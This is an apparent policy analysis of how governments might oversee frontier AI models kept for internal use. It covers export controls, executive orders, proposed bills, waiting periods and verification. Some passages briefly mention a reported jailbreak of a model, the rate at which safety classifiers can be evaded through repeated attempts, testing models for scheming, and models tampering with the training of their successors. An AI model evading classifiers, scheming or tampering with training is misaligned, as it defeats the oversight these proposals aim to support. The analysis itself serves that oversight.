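| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company | In the extreme, no development or deployment | Nobody |
| EU Code (2025) | Each signatory | No development, sale or use until the signatory judges the risk acceptable | The AI Office, through the AI Act |
| SB 53 (2025) | Each large developer | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | California's attorney general |

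The "if" therefore survived almost intact, but the "then" became weaker in American law than it had been in the first promises. Companies also revised their own frameworks. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026, which SB 53 would not have prevented because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks. Even so, the written thresholds have had some effect. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026 because of a threshold it had set for itself, although no American law required it to.

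### From a private warning to an executive order

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that its then-unreleased model, Mythos, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The public knew of the model only from a leak three days earlier. Anthropic had a commercial interest in being believed, but its warnings could also have led to restrictions on its own product.

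Officials responded quickly. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with industry in late April. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. In May, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, early access to new models.

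On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. By then the case for it was partly public, because Anthropic had published a long system card and outsiders had tested Mythos Preview. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, treats the Mythos episode as the public part of the order's backstory, which leaves open how much else officials had seen.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but has no duty to publish the tests or the threshold.

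Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The relevant section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

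The order also addresses the shortage of repairs that Project Glasswing ran into by directing the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws, check the results and help distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse, and that collecting sensitive details of models and flaws in federal systems would give attackers another target.

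### Why internal-only models may escape the order

The order lets developers of unreleased models ask officials to determine whether "model(s) under development" qualify as covered. But the 30 days in the access clause are counted back from the date on which developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", so if a company has no such plan, there is no date to count from.

If the order had existed when Anthropic was preparing Mythos Preview, the 30 days before the partner release on 7 April would have begun on 8 March. Anthropic's staff had been using the model widely since 24 February, so officials could have gone 12 days without access even if Anthropic had cooperated fully. The 30-day period would never have begun for Model 2, because Anthropic did not intend to release it.

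The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It accepts that the phrase about models under development might cover undisclosed models, but finds it unclear whether determining a model's status involves giving the government access, and at what stage. Under a broad reading, the NSA could test a model as soon as it outperformed the company's other models. But participation is voluntary, so a company that preferred the narrow reading could choose not to ask for a determination.

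Another reason the benchmarks leave out some internal models is that they measure cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at AI research might not qualify, although a company has the most reason to keep that kind of model for itself.

### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used a different power to impose it on two models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department told the company to cut off access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

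The US directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It said the weaknesses were minor and also present in other models. In a statement quoted by LBC, it added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

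The government did not publish the order to Anthropic, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The article describes the order to Anthropic as a familiar use of this power but unprecedented in breadth, because it covered all foreigners everywhere instead of particular buyers.

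Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access under the controls. But the reportedly leaked letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the America First Policy Institute, which also cites reports that a successor finished training in late June without facing any controls. If those reports are right, foreign staff could have used a stronger model while customers could not use a weaker one even with its safeguards on.

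On 26 June the department let selected partners and their foreign employees use the models again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. According to the letter to Anthropic, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a licence was "no longer required". By then Anthropic had trained new classifiers against behaviour described in a report by Amazon, and CAISI had stress-tested them. CyberScoop reports that the classifiers were expected to block the techniques 99.9 percent of the time, but to flag more harmless coding requests. That is strong protection against a casual user, but an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, unless Anthropic noticed the failures and closed the account.

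According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not learn from this what it had to do to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe deployments, but in a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

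The episode probably also made voluntary requests harder to refuse, because a developer that has just watched its rival lose its best product overnight has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

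### How the government has carried out the order

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not reveal what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that the White House did not plan to publish the document later. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from people who attended the meetings.

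Mills was told that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. If officials enforced these limits, they would restrict internal use more than the state laws do. But the limits would apply only to models intended for release, and officials encouraged developers to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Staff could therefore use a model for months before reviewers received it, if they received it at all.

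Even the participants had to rely on memory, Mills reported in September, because the White House had not let them photograph or scan the final document in August. One source described its definition of a covered model as the government telling industry, "you know what I mean". It was still unclear who would review the models. The document also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release, although the Hugging Face breach had happened only weeks earlier.

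Developers outside the meetings had even less information. According to Fortune (2026), some worry that excluding open models from the framework could push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. The framework therefore also omits the Chinese open models that most concern Washington, though a voluntary American framework could do little about those. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. The charge that secrecy favours large companies seems fair in one respect, because a small developer can't prepare for a threshold it has never seen, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI can ask the officials it already meets. But many small developers will never build a covered model, so their main problem may be uncertainty.

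The administration took a more public step on 29 September, when Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

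The accord covers unreleased models more clearly than the June order does. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's promise to monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", with no mention of a planned release. But none of the four steps sets a threshold at which a company must stop, so the accord has less of an if-then structure than the Seoul commitments.

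On 3 December, the companies agreed with US officials to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), so there is little to audit until then.

### Can policy rest on evidence the public cannot see?

The main worry about secret assessments is that companies with a stake in the outcome supply the evidence and nobody outside can correct it. A company might exaggerate a model's abilities to attract customers or to encourage rules that burden its rivals, or understate them to avoid restrictions. Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit either motive neatly. It warned officials about Mythos in March, then in June played down the weakness that officials had found in Fable. Both assessments may have been honest, but outsiders could not judge the second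 while the order was in force.

Public evidence has already proved useful in this field. Critics could put Mythos Preview's Firefox score in context only because Anthropic had disclosed that nearly all the successes relied on two bugs. If a classified benchmark had the same weakness, the NSA might notice it, but thousands of other security researchers would be unable to examine the benchmark.

Some of this evidence is dangerous to publish. A description of the Fable jailbreak would have helped attackers until Anthropic blocked it, and a benchmark built on unrepaired flaws would give them a list of targets. Publishing test questions would also let developers train their models on them, and the scores would then mean little. These are good reasons to keep exploits and test items secret, but much weaker reasons to hide the definition of a covered model, the identity of the reviewers or the legal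 basis of an order.

Governments have previously kept evidence secret while making the rules public. The 1969 biological weapons review was secret, but Nixon announced the resulting policy. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process keeps individual flaws secret, but its charter is public. With the August framework, the White House has kept both the evidence and the rules secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) argues that such thresholds form a gate that nobody can challenge. Developers can decline to take part, but they risk a letter like Anthropic's.

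Another reply is that officials can test models themselves instead of taking a company's word. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards. These tests verify companies' claims better than an outsider could from a published report, but their coverage depends on which models companies choose to hand over. The government's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency about the results, the Congressional Research Service notes.

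The testers' independence matters too. Gizmodo described a White House directive to CAISI in June as defanging the unit. The order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA, which was using Mythos by April and so has an interest in who else gets such models. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a more reassuring precedent because METR could say publicly that it found parts of the argument weak. Officials who disagree with a classified assessment have no comparable way to tell the public.

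Outsiders can do little with secret evidence, as a claim from June shows. *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) reports Senate testimony to that effect and presents it as the reason for the export controls, although Anthropic described the same order as a response to a jailbreak of Fable. If the testimony is accurate, it is far more alarming than any published test of the model. How alarming depends on whether Mythos started with access to those networks, whether anyone was defending them and what counted as breaking in. Outsiders cannot establish any of this, so the claim is a poor basis for public argument, whatever officials privately know.

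Reassuring secret assessments pose the same problem. At the 3 December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption would need to know which methods the officials had examined and how long they expected their assessment to remain true.

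## Which rules have been proposed for withheld capabilities, and would they work?

Proposals since 2025 range from a monthly report to a government power to stop a company's own staff from using a model. An invented case makes them easier to compare. Suppose Halden, the maker of the waterworks model, finishes training a strong new model on 1 March 2027. Its staff use the model until 1 September, mainly to write code and help train a successor, and Halden never releases or announces it. Nothing goes badly wrong and nobody leaks. Halden has offices in California, New York and Dublin, earns well over $500 million a year and obeys all applicable laws. The important questions about each rule are when an official first learns of the model and what the official can then check or stop.

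Under existing law, officials in California and New York would probably learn of the model around 31 March, when Halden sent each state its quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. If Halden had chosen to report to California every six months, that summary would arrive on 30 June, when two-thirds of the model's working life was over. Officials in both states could read what Halden wrote but could not order it to stop. The EU's AI Office might hear of the model during training, but only on an untested reading of the AI Act, and Halden could probably avoid the question by keeping the model from its Dublin staff. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, too late for this model. Executive Order 14409 would not require Halden to tell anyone.

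### Reports and notices

The mildest of the America First Policy Institute's three options is regular reporting. Companies would tell the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices, perhaps monthly, what their best undisclosed models could do and how much computing power they used to run them. They would also report weaknesses in the models and in their own infrastructure. Halden's first report would arrive by 31 March, no sooner than a quarterly summary. Its content would be better, because officials could compare benchmark scores from month to month, while a risk summary may contain no numbers. The computing figure may be the most useful item, because Halden could hardly describe a model as a minor experiment if the figure showed that it was running half the company's research.

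A notice tied to a threshold would come earlier. The institute wants disclosure as soon as any system, finished or not, matches or beats the company's best model on the government's classified benchmark. Developers test unfinished versions during training, so Halden might have to give notice in February. A threshold relative to the company's best model also stays current, unlike a fixed score that every new model soon passes. But training produces a series of slightly better versions, and taken literally, the rule would require a notice for each one. A workable rule needs to specify a minimum improvement and include tests of abilities other than hacking. The institute would add tests later for areas such as biological weapons, though for a model like Halden's the ability to do AI research matters at least as much.

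In 2025, Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research recommended that companies write a system card for a highly advanced model before staff begin using it, and share the card with cleared employees and relevant government agencies. They also recommended that companies test the model for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals), give staff access according to need, have a board and a dedicated team oversee internal use, and plan with governments for emergencies. Under these rules, an official would read about Halden's model before 1 March, but only Halden could hold it back. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and security help in return for such openness. That might persuade a reluctant company to start reporting, but officials who have helped power its data centres may be less eager to act on bad news about it.

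Reporting rules depend on the honesty and effort of the people who write the reports. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework for California's law and keeps another for its own use. One answer is to make executives personally responsible. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to make them sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. This would give them a reason to ask questions before signing, but they could still truthfully sign a vague statement.

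Jayapal's more promising idea is to license the company instead of the model, so that basic duties apply whether or not Halden sells anything. Her plan is still a framework rather than an introduced bill, and it does not define "AI company".

### Access for officials and evaluators

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Energy Department ask developers for code, training data and even model weights. But Kwon and Casper observe that officials would first have to know whom to ask. An official could demand Halden's weights on 1 March but, without knowing what to inspect, would have no reason to. The bill also bans deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. If Halden refused the demand, the ban would not affect a model that it never meant to release.

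The America First Policy Institute's other two options address the first problem by giving the government both notice of a model and access to it. Officials could read the existing executive order as covering undisclosed models, which would keep participation voluntary, or the President could require the top companies to hand over new covered models. The NSA and the Treasury would then be testing Halden's model by 1 March. The institute names no statute that would let the President impose this requirement, and neither option would let the government make Halden stop.

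Putting evaluators inside the company would let outsiders observe a model over a longer period. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made this the first step of a three-step plan and called it the key to verifying any promise about pace. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. At Halden, they could learn of the model while it was still being planned. They would also see how months of fine-tuning and new tools had changed it by August, which a test in March could not show.

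Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this kind of access. According to thezvi, neither has quite provided full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would embed government evaluators instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI, because the evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. Unlike METR at Anthropic, they would not need the company's invitation, and they would report to a department with power to act.

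### Permission before use

Some bills that sound strict would not cover Halden's model, because they regulate releases and Halden plans none. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to review a model before its initial release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up testing before deployment, so whether it covers Halden's model would depend on how it defines deployment.

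The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered system must have earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering it to others. A model that nobody outside the company can use earns no such revenue. Covered incidents must also occur outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, so the bill would apparently not have covered the event that prompted it.

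Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would cover more of what companies do internally. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, lists its main duties for companies that train frontier models: publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting safety incidents and submitting to review by independent verification organisations. In the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could therefore stop work on an unreleased model, but only after learning of such a risk, and nothing in Halden's uneventful six months would qualify.

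The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test Halden's model before its staff started using it. Hashim and colleagues describe the ordinary power to block a model as applying to release. The clearest power over internal use is an emergency order, which the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), reserves for serious and immediate danger.

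The timing weakens the bill further. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, they would take effect on 1 July 2028, ten months after Halden had finished with its model. Until then, officials could halt a dangerous model but might have no way of learning that it existed. The sponsors could fix this by making a simple duty to report models in use start immediately, since such reports don't depend on finished safety standards.

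*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes the broadest power to stop a model. It sets out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News summarises in detail in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would assess the risks when they began training a new frontier model and again when they began using it internally. The government or its approved testers would examine the model. If the model posed an unacceptable risk or fell short of safety standards for its level of ability, officials could halt training, internal use or release. At Halden, that process would begin months before 1 March.

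Anthropic's November principles differ markedly from what it had asked for before. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government able to "block or deter the deployment" of dangerous models, and warned against heavy-handed powers. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than before. Until Anthropic backs a bill that includes the November powers, lawmakers have reason to treat the principles as a statement of intent.

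### Limits on pace

A model that passes every test could still help build its successor faster than people can examine the results. Amodei proposes that companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation. Officials could extend the wait. Halden could start using its model this way on 30 April after a 60-day wait, or on 30 May after a 90-day wait, so the wait would take up a third to a half of the six months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which in Halden's case would end on 15 March. During the wait, Anthropic can still use a model for safety and security research once it has judged internal use safe.

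The rule would delay AI progress as a whole only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Postponing superintelligence by one year would require a wait of about 174 days at the 60-day wait's rate of 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. The required wait is probably longer, because that rate falls as the wait grows, from 2.6 for the 14-day wait to 2.1 for the 60-day wait.

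These figures come from one model of a very uncertain process, and delay is only part of the purpose. The wait also gives people time to study a new model before it is used in training its successor, where any tampering by the model would do the most lasting damage. Sixty days is far longer than the 24-hour review that preceded wide internal use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's recent experience suggests that companies can use extra time well. The company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

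The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or the inputs to its development work. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that none of its research was fully autonomous, so such a ban would have affected it little at the time. Companies will probably resist a ban more once their methods depend on automation.

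OpenAI has supported common limits in more general terms. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's September call for a slower pace, and in early December he and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Standards that bind every company would remove the main excuse for racing, which is that a careful company only loses ground to a careless one. Amodei notes that, because of legal obstacles, companies would need government support for some forms of coordination. That support is doubtful while Donald Trump is president, because in September he dismissed the calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

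Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A limit on growth could protect the leader if every company had to stop where it stood. But Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that push the frontier forward, so a company in second place could keep going while the leader waited. A law that applied the wait to every strong new model would remove this advantage for companies behind the leader. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, rejects pacing as too weak and wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. His ban would also apply before release, but officials would still need a way to find out what companies had built.

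### Limiting private advantage

None of the rules so far would stop Halden from keeping a safe and very profitable capability to itself for years. A bar on long private advantage would set a date by which a company had to share a capability or stop using it. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three main bills includes such a bar. The America First Policy Institute's access options would end a company's exclusive hold on a capability by giving it to the government. Jayapal's charter would instead limit what a company could do with its lead, by keeping AI companies out of search, social media, retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.

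A fixed release deadline would be dangerous for the capabilities that companies have most reason to withhold. If Halden's model finds zero-days in waterworks, a six-month limit could give attackers the model before anyone had fixed those flaws. A duty to share what the model produces seems more sensible. Halden could keep the model but would have to report the flaws the model found and, after six months, explain to an official why nobody else should have access. This duty would do less about the research advantage, which doesn't produce a list of flaws to report.

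Assuming that each proposal were already in force and Halden complied, its model would fare as follows.

| Rule | When an official first learns | What the official can check | What the official can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York law | About 31 March; possibly 30 June in California | Halden's own summary | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Arguably during training | Documents and the model | Untested for internal use |
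| Executive Order 14409 | Never, unless Halden volunteers | Hacking ability, if Halden gives access | Nothing |
| Monthly reports (America First Policy Institute) | By 31 March | Test scores and computing use, as reported | Nothing |
| Required access (America First Policy Institute) | By 1 March | The model | Nothing specified |
| System card before internal use (Stix and colleagues) | Before 1 March | The card | Nothing |
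| FRONTIER | At an outside review, or after an incident | The reviewers' findings | Development, if catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR's licence; American AI Security Act | Never, without a planned release | Nothing | Nothing |
| SAFE AI | Before 1 March | The model, from inside Halden | Release; internal use in an emergency; excessive growth |
| Amodei's five principles | Around the start of training | The model and Halden's practices | Training, internal use and release |

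### What the rules would cost

The harm from a leak of government files would depend on what they contain. A notice that Halden has a new model would mostly interest its competitors. The monthly reports would be more dangerous because they would list weaknesses in the company's infrastructure that a thief could use to steal the model. A government copy of the weights would be worse still, because it would give thieves a second place to steal them from. Officials can avoid much of this danger by testing on the company's own machines and taking away only the results. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry group's complaint that the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER rules would put trade secrets at risk. Testing on the company's machines would also address part of that complaint.

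Misuse by the state is harder to prevent, because some supporters of government access want the government to use the models. The America First Policy Institute calls hacking abilities at the level of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for the national security agencies. An inspector who finds such an ability at Halden might therefore want to acquire it. Giving the testing to CAISI, as SAFE AI would, puts it in the Commerce Department, which does not run spying operations. But that department's unexplained order to Anthropic in June shows that a civilian department can also use its power abruptly. A written rule that evaluators may test a model but not use it for anything else would help, as would a board on which several departments vote, as they do on software flaws.

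A handful of rich companies could easily handle the paperwork, but delay could be expensive. At Anthropic's recent pace of training new models, the company might already have a better model by the time a 60-day review cleared one for internal use. If every weekly update restarted the review, internal use would be impossible. Reviews therefore have to follow only substantial changes, which again raises the question of who decides what is substantial. Kwon and Casper also warn that a badly drawn line between research and use could discourage legitimate research. Halden's safety team, for example, might need the new model on the first day to find out what is wrong with it.

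Companies could also move their work to places with weaker rules. Halden can avoid some European duties by switching the model off in Dublin. Within the United States, a federal minimum would give companies less to gain by moving between states. The main bills would allow stricter state laws, although FRONTIER as first introduced would have blocked many of them. Moving abroad is slower because training needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and a rule could apply to both the company and the data centre. The larger worry is that foreign developers would overtake American ones. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, but he thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions without being overtaken, and thezvi considers its lead over China larger than Amodei does.

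Strict rules for internal use could tempt a company to release a model too early. If Halden needed a difficult permit to use its model privately but an easy one to sell it, it would have a reason to sell. A waiting period has a milder version of this effect, because a company that cannot yet use a model for research has spare computing power to serve customers. Current law gives companies a reason to withhold models instead, because many duties begin only at release. The best protection against both incentives is to test a model the same way on 1 March whether or not its developer plans to sell it. A deadline for government review can also do harm. The American AI Security Act would let a company deploy a model if officials failed to finish their review on time, so an understaffed agency could end up approving models by default.

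### Can anyone verify compliance?

| Demand | What verification needs | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Common tests, and records of training runs to check that no model is missing | Companies have records; officials do not routinely check them |
| Notice at a threshold | An agreed benchmark and proof that the company ran it | Partly, for hacking |
| Government testing | Skilled staff and secure access to the model | Yes, for companies that volunteer |
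| Evaluators inside companies | Independent people with full access and freedom to report | Partly, at Anthropic; promised at OpenAI |
| Approval before internal use | Safety standards, a definition of internal use, and access logs | Logs only |
| A waiting period | Records showing which model did which research task | Probably, inside companies; no outside check |
| Limits on capability growth | A precise measure that works across companies | No |
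| Limits on computing power | Counts of chips and records of their use | Partly |
| A bar on long private advantage | The date of first use and a fair comparison with public models | No |

Compliance would be hardest to measure for the limit on capability growth. Suppose CAISI forbade a company to improve its models at more than twice the earlier pace. Even with inside access, METR could not estimate Anthropic's pace precisely enough to show whether it had doubled, so METR could not have said whether Anthropic had broken such a rule. Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce, but they would not restrict the improvements that AI research makes without extra chips, which are the reason for wanting a limit.

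A waiting period looks easier to check, because an evaluator could search the logs for research jobs that used the new model too soon. But jobs with two purposes would be a problem. If Halden's model fixes a fault in the training code during a security review, it has also improved its successor. Halden might also delay declaring training complete while staff used an unfinished version. Counting the wait from when a version first matches the company's previous best would close that loophole.

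Staffing is the most immediate constraint on the rules that rely on testing. OpenAI's federal blueprint assumes a private industry of assessors that barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent. It also warns that any such gate would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations, but Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says these lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Six evaluators at each of five companies, matching METR's team at Anthropic, would come to 30 people, which is a manageable number. Hiring them would still be difficult, as METR has found, and AI companies can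 usually pay more than a government.

Evaluators cannot examine a model they do not know about. An official could check whether a company's list of models is complete by comparing the list with the company's use of chips. If Halden's records showed two months of heavy training that matched no model on its list, the official could ask what that training had produced. This check would catch large models more reliably than small models or fine-tuned versions of existing ones. To find those, officials would still depend on employees willing to speak up.
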